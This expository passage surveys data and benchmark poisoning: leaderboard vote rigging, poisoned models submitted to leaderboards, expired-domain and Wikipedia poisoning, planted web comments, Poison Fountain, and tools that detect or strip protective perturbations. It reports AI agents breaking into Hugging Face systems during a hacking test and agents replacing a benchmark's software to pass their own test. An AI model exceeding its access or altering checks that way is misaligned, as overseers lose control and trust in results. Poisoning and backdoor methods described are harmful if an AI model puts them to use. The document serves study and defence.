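*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to rig rankings with fewer wasted requests. The site has more than 190 models, and any one of them appears in only about 1% of comparisons, so an attacker who votes only when a chosen model appears wastes most requests. But that model can also move up when the one just above it loses to a third model, because the loss lowers its rival's score. In simulations based on 1.7 million real votes, a few hundred dishonest votes of this kind could improve a model's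 rank. In one demonstration, a model rose 15 places, whereas about 27,000 ordinary votes moved it by only one.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, November 2026) tested strategic voting and two other strategies on about 100,000 LMArena votes covering 55 models. Strategic voting raised models by up to 20 places. Strategic nomination, which means entering copies of another model that usually loses to the promoted model but beats its rivals, raised them by up to 15. Strategic prompting, in which people vote honestly but ask only questions that suit the promoted model, also raised models by up to 15 places. Requests in Hungarian, for example, moved one model from 33rd to 18th. Nomination and prompting together raised one model by 45 places.

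Strategic prompting is the hardest of these to call cheating, because every vote is honest. Like an unlearnable picture with its correct label, it passes any check of individual items. A site can respond by grouping similar requests and giving each group equal weight, but an attacker can choose a group that is harder to spot than requests in one language. Fleisig and colleagues tried to counter nomination by giving less weight to wins by low-ranked models. This cut the largest possible rise from 15 places to 8, but the average rise increased slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81.

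Moving a model up two or three places usually took less than 2% of the votes. Fleisig and colleagues found that the number needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard, so on LMArena's main text ranking, which has more than 5 million votes, 2% would be about 100,000. A model with many rivals just above it needs far fewer votes than one facing a large gap, which may be why Min and colleagues sometimes needed only hundreds. All these results come from simulations, since none of the researchers wanted to corrupt a live ranking.

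### Leaderboards as a route for malicious models

A high leaderboard rank can also help an attacker distribute a poisoned model. Suri, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) looked at 24 leaderboards in *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* and listed half of them as accepting outside models and having public test data. On such a leaderboard, an attacker can take a good public model, train it on poisoned examples together with the test items, and submit the result as an improved version.

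The researchers calculated the leaderboard ranks themselves and never submitted a poisoned model. For one language model, they used 198 test questions and 100 poisoned examples. Its rank would have risen from 59th to 27th, and it put a fraudulent link into 89.9% of its product-review summaries. A text-search model would have risen from 57th to 26th while favouring negative documents about a chosen company 97.7% of the time. Attack success rates ranged from 83% to 98.7% across text search, text generation, speech and images.

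A model's owner can make the model easier to recognise on a voting site by training it to have a harmless-looking habit, such as a standard opening phrase. In simulated votes, the researchers used such habits to identify their own models with an error rate of at most 0.2%.

They did not measure how many people would download a model because of its rank, but they found that people readily use altered versions from unofficial sources. In May 2025, one person's compressed copy of a small Microsoft model had 304,000 downloads, nearly as many as the original's 316,000.

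Suri and colleagues recommend keeping most test data secret so that an attacker cannot train on it. The speech model's benchmark did not disclose the recordings it used for comparison, so the researchers could not train on them, and the poisoned model would have slipped from 15th place to 20th. But the model still spoke in a slow, sleepy voice whenever the text contained the trigger, and the benchmark did not test for this behavior.

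## What has been observed outside the laboratory

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) measured two ways an outsider could poison widely used datasets. They did not poison any of the datasets.

### Expired domains and timed edits

Large image collections such as LAION are lists of web addresses with captions. Each user downloads the pictures from the original sites, sometimes years after the list was compiled. In the meantime, some site owners let their domain names expire. Anyone can then buy an expired name and put different pictures at the old addresses. The buyer can't change the captions or add addresses to the list, but everyone who downloads the collection from then on gets the new pictures.

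In 2022, Carlini and colleagues searched ten collections for lapsed domains and checked what the domains would cost. Controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures, would have cost at most $60 a year. The table gives figures for six of the collections, and those in the last column are minimums.

| Collection | Year | Pictures (millions) | Share on lapsed domains | Share a buyer could control for $1,000 |
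|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% |

Older collections are more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed, but new ones are also vulnerable. On the day COYO-700M was released, a buyer could already have gained control of 0.1% of its images for under $1,000, because domains had lapsed during the nearly one year it took to compile the list.

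To find out whether people still downloaded these collections, the researchers bought six expired domains for each and logged the requests. They counted a visitor as downloading a collection only if the visitor requested at least 90% of the collection's pictures listed at those domains, and if those pictures made up at least half of the visitor's requests. By this strict count, more than 800 downloads in six months would have included poisoned pictures if the team had served them, but its server returned an error message instead.

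The researchers then used their own computers to test what poison delivered this way could do. They replaced 1,000 pictures in LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the collection, choosing ones with suitable captions on domains that would have cost $1,000 in total. A model trained on the altered collection gave a chosen picture the intended wrong label in 60% of cases. Attempts to make a filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe succeeded more than 90% of the time. Lapsed domains are therefore useful to a saboteur who wants a specific mistake, but of little use for lowering a model's general performance, because they held less than 2% of the pictures in each of the big collections and the perturbation experiments needed 40% or more.

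The other route is through Wikipedia. Wikimedia, the organisation that hosts the encyclopedia, copies it twice a month, and developers train on these copies. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but if the copying program reaches an article before they do, the false text stays in that copy permanently. The program works through the articles in a regular order, and Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given one. They combined these predictions with 18 months of records of how quickly editors reverted changes, and estimated that an attacker could get false text into 6.5% of the English articles. In other languages the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

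The researchers made no edits themselves, and they note that Wikipedia would probably block anyone who vandalised articles on that scale. An attacker would more realistically add a few false statements to articles that hardly anybody watches.

Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten collections about the problem. Six collections now come with a digital fingerprint of each picture, and the researchers added an option to the most popular download program that rejects any picture whose fingerprint has changed. The option protects people who use it, but it also discards pictures that a site has merely resized. Three collections that appeared after the paper's first version had no such fingerprints. Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness in how it copies articles. The researchers suggested copying articles in random order or holding each copy back while editors review recent changes,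 but they do not report that Wikimedia did either.

### Comments on other people's websites

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied a route that requires no purchase and no precise timing, which is to post comments on web pages. They estimated how often a planted comment would end up in a language model's training data by multiplying three probabilities:

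P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013.

The first number comes from about 182,000 pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive where developers get much of their training text. For the other two, the researchers replaced real comments with planted ones in saved copies of pages, then ran the copies through software used to build open training collections. Of these pages, 28.8% met the rules on things such as length and repetition. Of those, 40.4% passed a language check, and 47.1% of the pages still left passed a quality check.

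An inclusion rate of 0.13% is small, but it is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open training collection (0.067%). Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough for a backdoor. To get that many into the data, an attacker would have to try nearly 190,000 pages chosen at random. Only about 6,300 of those would have comments, and automated posting could cover that many.

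The true rate is probably lower. The estimate assumes that an attacker can post on every page with comments, although some sites require an account. The planted comments also replaced comments already on the page, so spam filters and moderators had no chance to remove them. Graf and colleagues found that planting text through online advertisements would not work, because the text that crawlers save does not include advertisements.

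The researchers also trained small models on data with known amounts of planted text that favoured one company over a rival. The models learned this preference, but ordinary fine-tuning removed much of it. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. If that trend continues in much larger models, planted opinions will be hard to detect in a finished product even if they were in the training data.

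### Poison Fountain

Carlini and Graf and their colleagues took care not to harm anybody, but Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, is meant to do harm. It gives website owners links to hide in their pages. Human visitors won't notice the links, but crawlers will follow them to a practically endless supply of faulty code. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, quotes the project's website as calling machine intelligence a threat to the human species and saying "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems".

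This aim goes well beyond protective poisoning. Nightshade's makers wanted developers to buy licences, but Poison Fountain's statement makes no exception for developers who ask permission. Website owners did not write the faulty code they serve, so it protects their writing or pictures only if it leads crawler operators to avoid their sites altogether.

People who deploy the project can narrow its aim again. *Discourse Poison Fountain*, a plug-in for popular forum software, adds the hidden links to every page it shows to visitors who have not logged in. But by default it lists the poisoned pages in the standard file that asks crawlers to stay away from parts of a site. Crawlers that respect the file never collect the poison, but datasets built by crawlers that ignore it may still carry the poison to trainers who did nothing wrong.

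In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced how far such material has spread by examining Poison Fountain and two crawler tarpits. Tarpits are programs that waste a crawler's time by trapping it in an endless maze of generated pages. Common Crawl had stored 564 different documents from three addresses disclosed on Reddit. One page from Nepenthes, a tarpit released in January 2025, was also in FineWeb, a published dataset for training language models.

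Filters did little to stop the faulty code. The researchers found invented facts, misused programming tools or broken logic in 66.5% of Poison Fountain's code samples, yet 93.6% of the samples passed a public set of filters for training code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary GitHub code. Only 16.4% of the tarpit text passed filtering, but a trivial formatting change raised this to 91.9%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these filters check a document's form but not whether its content is correct.

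Sabotage material has therefore reached training datasets outside the laboratory, at least on a small scale, but this does not show that it has affected a model. Comparing the 564 documents with the 250 that planted a backdoor is misleading, because those 250 all taught the model the same response to the same trigger, whereas tarpit pages are mostly babble and Poison Fountain's samples contain many unrelated mistakes. Real code is also full of mistakes, and models still learn to program from it. One page in FineWeb will have no noticeable effect on a model.

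However, the search covered only three known addresses, so it would have missed the same material on sites whose owners had not disclosed it. Private developers also run their own crawlers, and outsiders can't inspect what those have collected.

Few people seem to be poisoning data so far. Zhang and colleagues examined 931,640 Reddit posts from November 2022 to June 2026 and found 3,312 actions against AI that people discussed or reported taking. Only 4.6% of these involved data poisoning. Cloaking images with tools like Glaze was much more common, and blocking crawlers is even more popular. By July 2025, more than a million customers of Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, had chosen to block AI crawlers.

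TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of a "huge risk of collateral damage". That damage would probably fall hardest on small developers and universities, which often rely on public datasets and standard filters. A large company has the resources to run the code it collects and throw out whatever fails.

### Planted facts in search answers

News stories about poisoned AI often describe a problem with retrieval rather than training. Many chatbots and search engines retrieve web pages when somebody asks a question, then have a language model summarise them. A false page can produce a false answer without changing the model's parameters, and the error should stop once the page disappears. A falsehood learned in training remains until the developer retrains the model, and it can appear even with web search turned off.

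Timing often shows whether a chatbot picked up a false claim in training or through search. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page about the best hot-dog eaters among technology reporters. The page was entirely invented and ranked the journalist first. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating it. Despite the post's title, they had almost certainly found the page through search, because developers don't train and release a new model overnight.

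The same explanation fits the best-known case from Reddit. A Reddit group devoted to data poisoning started in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). AdNews reports that misinformation groups once got a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies into DuckDuckGo's AI search summary. Benchmark.pl's *AI dało się nabrać. Fake z Reddita "uśmiercił" Trumpa* (2026) also traces the story to a Reddit discussion. Neither the summary nor the number of followers is evidence that any model learned the story in training.

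Businesses also do this to make money. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reports that peptide sellers spammed a Reddit community of "biohackers" to influence what AI search tools recommend.

*Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) reports an experiment on three AI tools for scientific research. Planted data misled all three, whichever of two aims the attacker had. Much of the resistance the tools seemed to show under some prompts came from poor searching. They used search terms that were too simple or too complicated and never found the false data, so a tool with better search might be easier to fool. Sometimes a tool did find the data but rejected it because it had not been peer reviewed.

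Planted false claims could still get into later models, since crawlers collect Reddit posts and web pages for training too. Whether a model then treats them as true probably depends on how much else has been written about the subject. Millions of pages report on an American president, so they would heavily outnumber a few hundred posts claiming he died of rabies. Nobody else has written about hot-dog contests between technology reporters, so a single page could be the only one on the subject in a model's training data. Rewriting training text with a language model, as some developers do, would not reliably remove planted claims. When Graf and colleagues tested it, rewriting removed nonsense strings but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims.

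### Sabotage by other means

The clearest known case of deliberate damage to a company's AI training involved an intern rather than planted web data. In October 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed the intern that August for maliciously interfering with the training of models in a research project. It said its commercial products were unaffected and rumours about the scale of the losses were greatly exaggerated.

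The ByteDance case shows that some people, including company insiders, have a motive to sabotage legitimate training. An insider who can interfere with training directly has little need for an invisible perturbation. Poisoning is more useful to outsiders, or to insiders who can supply data but can't change anything else. ByteDance said nothing publicly until about two months after the dismissal, when rumours were already circulating.

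Hugging Face runs a website where researchers and companies share models and datasets, including many benchmarks. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous system of AI agents broke into part of its production systems in July 2026, using a malicious dataset that exploited weaknesses in the software that processes uploads. The agents then obtained passwords and similar credentials and reached a limited set of internal datasets. No model had to train on the malicious dataset for the attack to work.

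Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that OpenAI announced five days later that its own models had carried it out while taking an internal test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

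The agents were apparently looking for test material. Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, reports that they reached, among other things, five customer datasets that appeared to be related to benchmarks. Leaked test material can inflate later scores even if no file was changed.

Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models or datasets on its site, and it checked that the software it distributes was clean. At the time, it was still working out whether the break-in had affected partner or customer data. Dubach notes that no unauthorised software change was released, but says this doesn't prove the agents couldn't make changes. An intruder with write access to a benchmark could alter its answer key at the source, and a few changed answers can reverse a close ranking.

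A case closer to benchmark poisoning occurred inside OpenAI, where agents replaced the stored copy of a trusted benchmark's software with their own version. OpenAI found no evidence that any other test run used the replacement. The agents were trying to pass their own test, not to mislead people who compare models, but an altered benchmark can produce false results whatever the motive.

### The record of confirmed cases

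None of these events is a confirmed case of a protective tool damaging a model whose maker had a right to the data, and none involved someone deliberately poisoning a public benchmark that others then relied on. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues wrote that they knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. The Poison Fountain campaign has since put faulty code within reach of crawlers, but finding that code in an archive would not show that it had damaged a model.

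Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs of an attack by searching two image collections for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. They found one such domain in CC3M, a collection of 3.3 million pictures, and none in LAION-400M. The domain in CC3M belonged to a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement.

That search was more informative than waiting for victims to come forward, but it had limits. By August 2022, 183 million of LAION-400M's pictures had changed since its release, nearly always for harmless reasons, and three-quarters of its 5.6 million domains had at least one changed picture. The researchers could look closely at only a few thousand domains. They also counted a picture as changed only if a model's description of it had shifted by more than a small amount, so they could have missed a subtle enough perturbation.

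A lack of reports from victims is even weaker evidence. An attack becomes public only if the victim notices it, recognises the cause and decides to tell people. Suppose 20 attacks have succeeded, and victims recognise one in five and disclose one in five of those. Each attack then has a 4% chance of becoming known, and the chance that the public has heard of none of them is 0.96²⁰, or about 44%. These rates are invented, but if the real ones are similar, a lack of reports would do little to help us distinguish 20 successful attacks from none.

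Developers have good reasons not to disclose poisoning. A company that reported damage from Nightshade would be admitting that it had trained on pictures whose owners objected, possibly during a lawsuit over such training. It would also show other attackers what works. Even the Hugging Face break-in, which both Hugging Face and OpenAI acknowledged, became public in stages. Fortune (2026) reported on July 29 that Hugging Face had published 23 pages on the incident, while OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its first statement and promised more in the coming weeks.

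The significance of a lack of reports also depends on the kind of attack. If availability poisoning had ruined a popular dataset, hundreds of independent users would have seen their models fail and had no reason to hide it, so the absence of such complaints is fairly reassuring. The same is true of crude changes to a well-known answer key. Backdoors and attacks on rarely used concepts would probably go unreported, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that none have happened.

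## Tests of methods that detect and remove poison

A trainer who can't rely on other victims to report an attack has to find the poison in their own data or train in a way that makes it harmless. Researchers have tested both approaches, mostly on CIFAR-10 and with perturbations from published protective methods.

### Recognising a poisoned dataset

Perturbations that reveal the label make a poisoned dataset unusually easy to learn. In *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023) describe a test based on this, in which the trainer fits a very simple network to the dataset and checks how many of the same pictures it labels correctly. On clean CIFAR-10, a linear classifier scored 46.5% and a two-layer network 57.3%. When every picture carried error-minimising noise, both scored over 99%. The researchers counted a dataset as poisoned if the simple network scored above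 70%.

The linear classifier missed some kinds of poison. On CIFAR-100 it scored only 37.4% with error-maximising noise and 40.3% with the version of error-minimising noise that Fu and colleagues designed to withstand adversarial training. The two-layer network scored at least 83% on both, compared with 26.5% on clean pictures. A three-layer network would be less useful, because it also fits clean pictures very well.

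A second test shifts every colour value in the training pictures up or down by a large constant. This removes much of what the pictures show but leaves the perturbations' pattern largely intact. A network trained on darkened CIFAR-10 pictures correctly labelled 49.1% of the undarkened pictures when the data was clean, and at least 97.9% with each of the six main poisons. It scored 91.0% with the noise that builds each pixel's change from its neighbours, a type of poison that a check for linear separability could miss.

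These figures are for fully poisoned datasets. With 60% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the darkening test still detected all five poisons tested, with scores between 73% and 79%. At 40%, the scores for three of the five fell below the 70% detection threshold.

The false-alarm rate is much less certain, because the researchers tested only three clean datasets. The two-layer network flagged none of them, but a test that wrongly flags half of all clean datasets would still flag none of three one time in eight. Some clean data is also easy to learn. Even a linear classifier can label about nine in ten handwritten digits correctly, so the simple-network test would wrongly flag a clean collection of digits as poisoned. Zhu, Yu and Gao did not try perturbations designed to evade their tests, although they called for other researchers to develop them.

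### Sorting poisoned items from clean ones

A trainer who knows only that a dataset contains poisoned pictures can't tell which ones to remove. In *Unlearnable Examples Detection via Iterative Filtering*, Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) separated poisoned pictures from clean ones by how quickly models learn the perturbations.

Their method trains a classifier on a random half of the data and stops early, when the classifier has learned the perturbations but little about the pictures. It then tests the classifier on the other half. A picture that the classifier gets wrong is probably clean, since a perturbation would have revealed its label. The method moves that picture into an extra class, so that a cat without a perturbation becomes a "clean cat". The next classifier trains on both sets of classes and learns to put other clean cats in the extra class. The rounds continue until one moves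 no more than 2% of the pictures. One round along the way retrieves poisoned pictures that have ended up among the clean ones.

The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 pictures that the method sorted correctly. The second column shows the percentage a trainer would get right by calling every picture clean or every picture poisoned, whichever is more accurate.

| Share poisoned | Same answer for all | Error-minimising noise | One changed pixel | Random class patterns | Robust error-minimising noise | Neighbour-based noise |
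|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 83.3 | 91.1 | 79.3 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| 40% | 60 | 88.9 | 92.9 | 80.2 | 82.2 | 60.0 |
| 60% | 60 | 95.9 | 95.3 | 94.0 | 85.0 | 40.8 |
| 80% | 80 | 98.1 | 96.0 | 96.1 | 90.5 | 82.4 |

For three of the five poisons, the method was slightly less accurate at a 20% poisoning rate than calling every picture clean. It did better on 100 ImageNet classes, where it sorted 88.8% to 93.0% of pictures correctly at the same rate, though the researchers tried only three poisons there. The paper's separate rates for missed poison and false alarms don't agree with its accuracy figures. The paper also doesn't test the method against a poisoner who makes the perturbations slower to learn to escape the filter.

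Yu and colleagues argue that failing to detect poison when little of the data is poisoned matters little, because a small share of unlearnable pictures hardly affects a model. This is true of the older poisons. Some newer ones damage a model when they cover only 40% or 50% of the data. They appeared after both detection papers, so neither shows whether its method would catch them.

### LightShed

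Nightshade's pictures can corrupt what a model learns about a concept while making up far less than 1% of its training data, so a filter has to judge each picture separately. Because anyone can download the protective tools, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, used them to produce poisoned pictures and trained a network to recognise what the tools had added.

Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, describe the steps. The network suppresses the content of a picture x and produces an estimate δ̂ of the perturbation. LightShed then calculates the estimate's entropy, a measure of how varied its values are. If the entropy is above a threshold, LightShed flags the picture and subtracts the estimate:

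x_clean = x − δ̂.

In tests by Foerster and colleagues, LightShed detected 99.98% of images poisoned with Nightshade and flagged no clean ones. A single trained network could recognise perturbations from several tools.

Martin and colleagues ran LightShed unchanged on 36 pictures, consisting of nine originals and copies of each treated with Glaze, Nightshade, or both. They found that using both tools made the perturbation easier to detect. Artists who use both for extra protection may therefore make their pictures easier to filter, although nine originals are too few for a reliable error rate.

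LightShed may be worse at removing some perturbations than at detecting Nightshade's. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) compared ways to strip protection from pictures, and tested LightShed on Mist, another tool against style imitation. They used small sets of pictures to train a generator to draw cats, then showed 15 people pairs of its drawings. In more than 85% of pairs, participants preferred the drawing based on pictures that Mist had never altered to the one based on pictures that LightShed had cleaned.

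The researchers conclude that LightShed fails to remove Mist's perturbation. But participants showed no significant preference between drawings based on clean pictures and those based on pictures that still carried the perturbation. LightShed's processing may therefore itself have spoiled the pictures, or the study may have been too small to detect Mist's effect.

Because LightShed learns from a tool's output, a saboteur can make poison harder to detect and remove by writing a private variant of the tool. The trainer would then have no examples of the new perturbation and could only hope that it resembles the public ones.

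### False alarms at scale

Suppose a filter catches 95% of poisoned pictures and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. A trainer runs it on a million pictures, 1,000 of which are poisoned. The filter flags 950 poisoned pictures and 9,990 clean ones, so only about one flagged picture in twelve is poisoned.

The harm from these false positives depends on what the trainer does with the flagged pictures. Discarding them all removes 1% of the clean data, which would hardly affect a large model. But if the trainer accused the people who supplied them, more than nine in ten accusations would be wrong. Checking the pictures by hand would not help much, since most perturbations are too faint to see.

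The 50 poisoned pictures that the filter misses could do more harm than the false alarms. About 45 Nightshade pictures were enough to spoil a typical concept in the generator that Shan and colleagues trained from scratch on a million pictures. If the saboteur had aimed all 1,000 pictures at one such concept, the remaining 50 might spoil it.

A filter with LightShed's reported rates would probably catch all 1,000 poisoned pictures. But a test without false alarms doesn't prove that the false-alarm rate is zero. A filter that wrongly flags one clean picture in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of flagging none in a test of 3,000 clean pictures. On a million clean pictures, it would wrongly flag about 1,000.

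### Training in spite of the poison

Adversarial training is a defence that doesn't try to find the poison. Its success depends heavily on how strongly the trainer disturbs each picture. Zhu, Yu and Gao tested this on CIFAR-10 pictures that all carried error-minimising noise of up to 8/255. With disturbances of up to 2/255, accuracy stayed at 10%. It rose to 69.9% at 4/255 and 76.5% at 6/255, then fell to 61.7% at 16/255, because strong disturbances also hide what the pictures show.

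They also proved that a poisoner can defeat weak adversarial training. If the poisoner can change each colour value four times as much as the trainer does, and the pictures have enough pixels, some set of perturbations keeps the classes linearly separable even after the trainer's disturbances, so the shortcut survives. A poisoner who expects adversarial training can therefore use stronger perturbations, but people may notice them. Zhu, Yu and Gao cite an earlier experiment in which adversarial training at 8/255 failed against poison at 16/255.

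Adversarial training needs much more computing time and leaves the model less accurate than ordinary training on clean data. Data augmentation, which means varying the pictures during training, usually needs less computing time than adversarial training. Zhu, Yu and Gao combined strong cropping and colour changes with disturbances computed on their small two-layer network. Models trained this way reached 88.0% accuracy despite error-minimising noise, compared with 84.0% for adversarial training. With error-maximising noise, they reached only 61.2%, compared with 84.8% for adversarial training.

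Another augmentation method, UEraser, makes several randomly altered versions of each picture early in training and has the model learn from the one with the highest loss. Dang, Sura and Xiong (October 2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, replaced the random choice with a search. They first train a surrogate model on the poisoned data until it relies on the shortcut. They then look for a combination of alterations T, chosen from up to 18 kinds such as shearing and blurring, that

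maximises ℓ(f(T(x)), y) − λ₁‖φ(T(x)) − φ(x)‖² − λ₂‖T(x) − x‖².

The first term is the surrogate's loss on the altered picture, which rises when the alteration breaks the shortcut. The other two terms limit how much the alteration changes the picture's features φ and its pixels, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much those changes count. The victim model then trains on the altered pictures.

Dang and colleagues tested the new method on six poisons, each applied to all of CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. With error-minimising noise, it recovered 80.0% accuracy, compared with 77.3% for random choices among the same alterations and 83.9% for UEraser. With neighbour-based noise, it recovered only 22.1%, compared with 48.0% for random choices and 89.4% for UEraser. UEraser did better on all six poisons, but it lowered accuracy on clean data to 91.9%, while the new method's was 95.6%.

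The poor result on neighbour-based noise is partly explained by the researchers' use of error-minimising noise when they searched for alterations. When they repeated the search for another poison, accuracy on that poison rose from 55.0% to 85.9%, still below UEraser's 90.2%. A trainer with a fully poisoned dataset could run the search on that dataset, but one with a little poison from several sources would not have such a clear target for the search.

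Dang and colleagues argue that their method would still work against a poisoner who knows about it, because if the poisoner makes the shortcut immune to one alteration, the search will favour others that still break it. They did not test this, and a poisoner who made the shortcut immune to most of the 18 alterations would leave the search few that could break it.

### Purification with generative models

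Many image generators work by turning noise into pictures, which lets them remove perturbations. The purifier adds enough random noise to a picture to hide the perturbation, then uses a generator to remove all the noise. The redrawn picture usually loses the perturbation along with some fine detail. *GLEAN* (2024) reports that one version, which adds noise and then uses a program for enlarging pictures, effectively removed Glaze's perturbations. The Glaze team replied that the pictures lose quality. According to Martin and colleagues, this version works less well on highly textured artwork, where the perturbation is harder to separate from the picture.

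Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BridgePure*, reduced the loss of detail by training the purifier on pairs of protected and unprotected versions of the same pictures. They assume that somebody who wants to strip the protection has a few unprotected pictures of the same kind, perhaps from before the owner started using the tool, and runs them through the public tool to make the pairs. BridgePure learns from these pairs how to turn a protected picture back into the original in small steps, using the protected picture at every step to preserve its details. The method requires no knowledge of how the tool works.

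The tests used nine poisons on CIFAR-10, each covering the whole training set. The table shows accuracy after training on the purified pictures for four of them. Training on clean data gave 94.0%. "Targeted adversarial noise" is related to error-maximising noise and pushes each picture towards a particular wrong class.

| Defence | Error-minimising noise | Targeted adversarial noise | Neighbour-based noise | One changed pixel |
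|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.8 | 9.5 | 13.5 | 13.7 |
| Adversarial training | 83.9 | 81.8 | 81.8 | 9.6 |
| Older purifier trained on 50,000 clean pictures | 88.5 | 90.8 | 91.4 | 87.9 |
| BridgePure with 500 pairs | 93.6 | 86.8 | 93.9 | 93.3 |
| BridgePure with 4,000 pairs | 93.9 | 92.9 | 93.6 | 93.5 |

Adversarial training fails against poisons that reveal the label through one pixel. It uses only small disturbances, while the poisoner can change that pixel completely. With 4,000 pairs, BridgePure raised accuracy above 92% for all nine poisons. It also worked on larger pictures. On 100 ImageNet classes poisoned with error-minimising noise, 500 pairs raised accuracy from 6.8% to 65.9%, close to the 66.2% reached with clean data. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tried several settings and reported the best result for each poison.

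The researchers also tried to imitate an artist's style, with the artist's consent. They protected 20 paintings with Glaze or Mist, trained BridgePure on pairs made from five or ten other paintings, and used it to purify the 20. A generator trained on the protected paintings produced pictures full of irregular patterns or blocks. The paper's example pictures from a generator trained on the purified paintings don't have these defects. Examples in one artist's style are weaker evidence than the accuracy figures, but they suggest that a scraper needs very few unprotected works to remove the protection.

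The researchers did not test perturbations redesigned to resist BridgePure. They suggest that protective tools could check whether a user owns the pictures, which would make it harder for strangers to create the pairs. This check would be difficult to enforce in a tool that runs on the user's own computer.

Pleimling and colleagues cleaned protected pictures without using paired images. They used general-purpose image models, which anyone can run or rent, on pictures protected by six schemes, not including Glaze or Nightshade. In one test, a generator learned Van Gogh's style from paintings protected with Mist, and a classifier listed the three most likely styles for each picture the generator produced. Without cleaning, Van Gogh was among the three for 1.3% of pictures. This rose to 48.2% when the paintings were cleaned with a method built to remove such protection, and to 74.6% when they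 were cleaned with an ordinary public image model.

The researchers also tested whether protection schemes could be redesigned to survive cleaning. They changed a scheme that protects photographs of faces from manipulation, so that each step in computing the perturbation accounted for the cleaning that would follow. Only 17% of a small set of photographs kept their protection. A similar redesign of a scheme for tracing misused pictures failed completely. In both cases the computation stopped making progress, so a better way of computing the perturbations might be more successful.

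The cleaning can also change what a picture shows. In the study of cat drawings, participants often thought that drawings based on pictures cleaned by one commercial model fitted their subject better than drawings based on the unpoisoned originals. This helps someone who wants attractive pictures of cats, but a hospital training a model on scans needs to know that the purifier hasn't redrawn a tumour as healthy tissue.

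### Removing poison and removing protection

None of these methods checks whether the trainer has permission to use the data. The hospital could use them on scans from a dishonest supplier, and a company could use them on an artist's portfolio against the artist's wishes.

The methods that remove perturbations most precisely may help unauthorised trainers more than legitimate ones. LightShed and BridgePure learn from examples made with a known tool. A company that scrapes art sites can guess that many artists used Glaze or Nightshade, download both and produce as many examples as it likes. A victim of sabotage may not know which tool the saboteur used, and a saboteur who wrote a private tool has no reason to share it. However, a supplier or artist who acted in good faith can give a legitimate trainer the unaltered originals.

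The main argument for publishing removal methods is that weak protection misleads the people who rely on it. Users had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade more than 8.8 million times, according to the LightShed project's website. An artist who trusts these tools may post work they would otherwise have kept offline. TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025) says the tools offer "only a false sense of protection". In an article from the University of Cambridge, Hanna Foerster said researchers "must let creatives know that they are still at risk". Publication also gives the tools' makers something to test improvements against, and Foerster's colleague Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi called it "a chance to co-evolve defenses".

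The argument against publishing removal methods is that artists can't recall pictures they have already posted. A better version of Glaze protects only new uploads, while a removal method also works on every copy already in a scraper's archive. A ready-made remover also lowers the cost of unlicensed training, which the protective tools are meant to raise.

Researchers can warn artists that a protection scheme is weak without releasing a working program that removes it. The LightShed team did roughly this, describing its method publicly but giving the code only to people who request it for research. Pleimling and colleagues released their code openly and informed the makers of the schemes they had broken. Restricting code still slows down less skilled users, but it achieves less now that general-purpose image models can do much of the same work. The case for publishing error rates and warnings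 therefore seems strong, while the case for releasing a specialised remover depends on whether it helps honest trainers enough to justify the harm to artists.

### Discarding instead of cleaning

Shawn Shan acknowledged that discarding flagged pictures gives both the trainer and the artist what they want most. Discarding them also avoids the risk that a purifier leaves some of the perturbation behind or distorts the picture.

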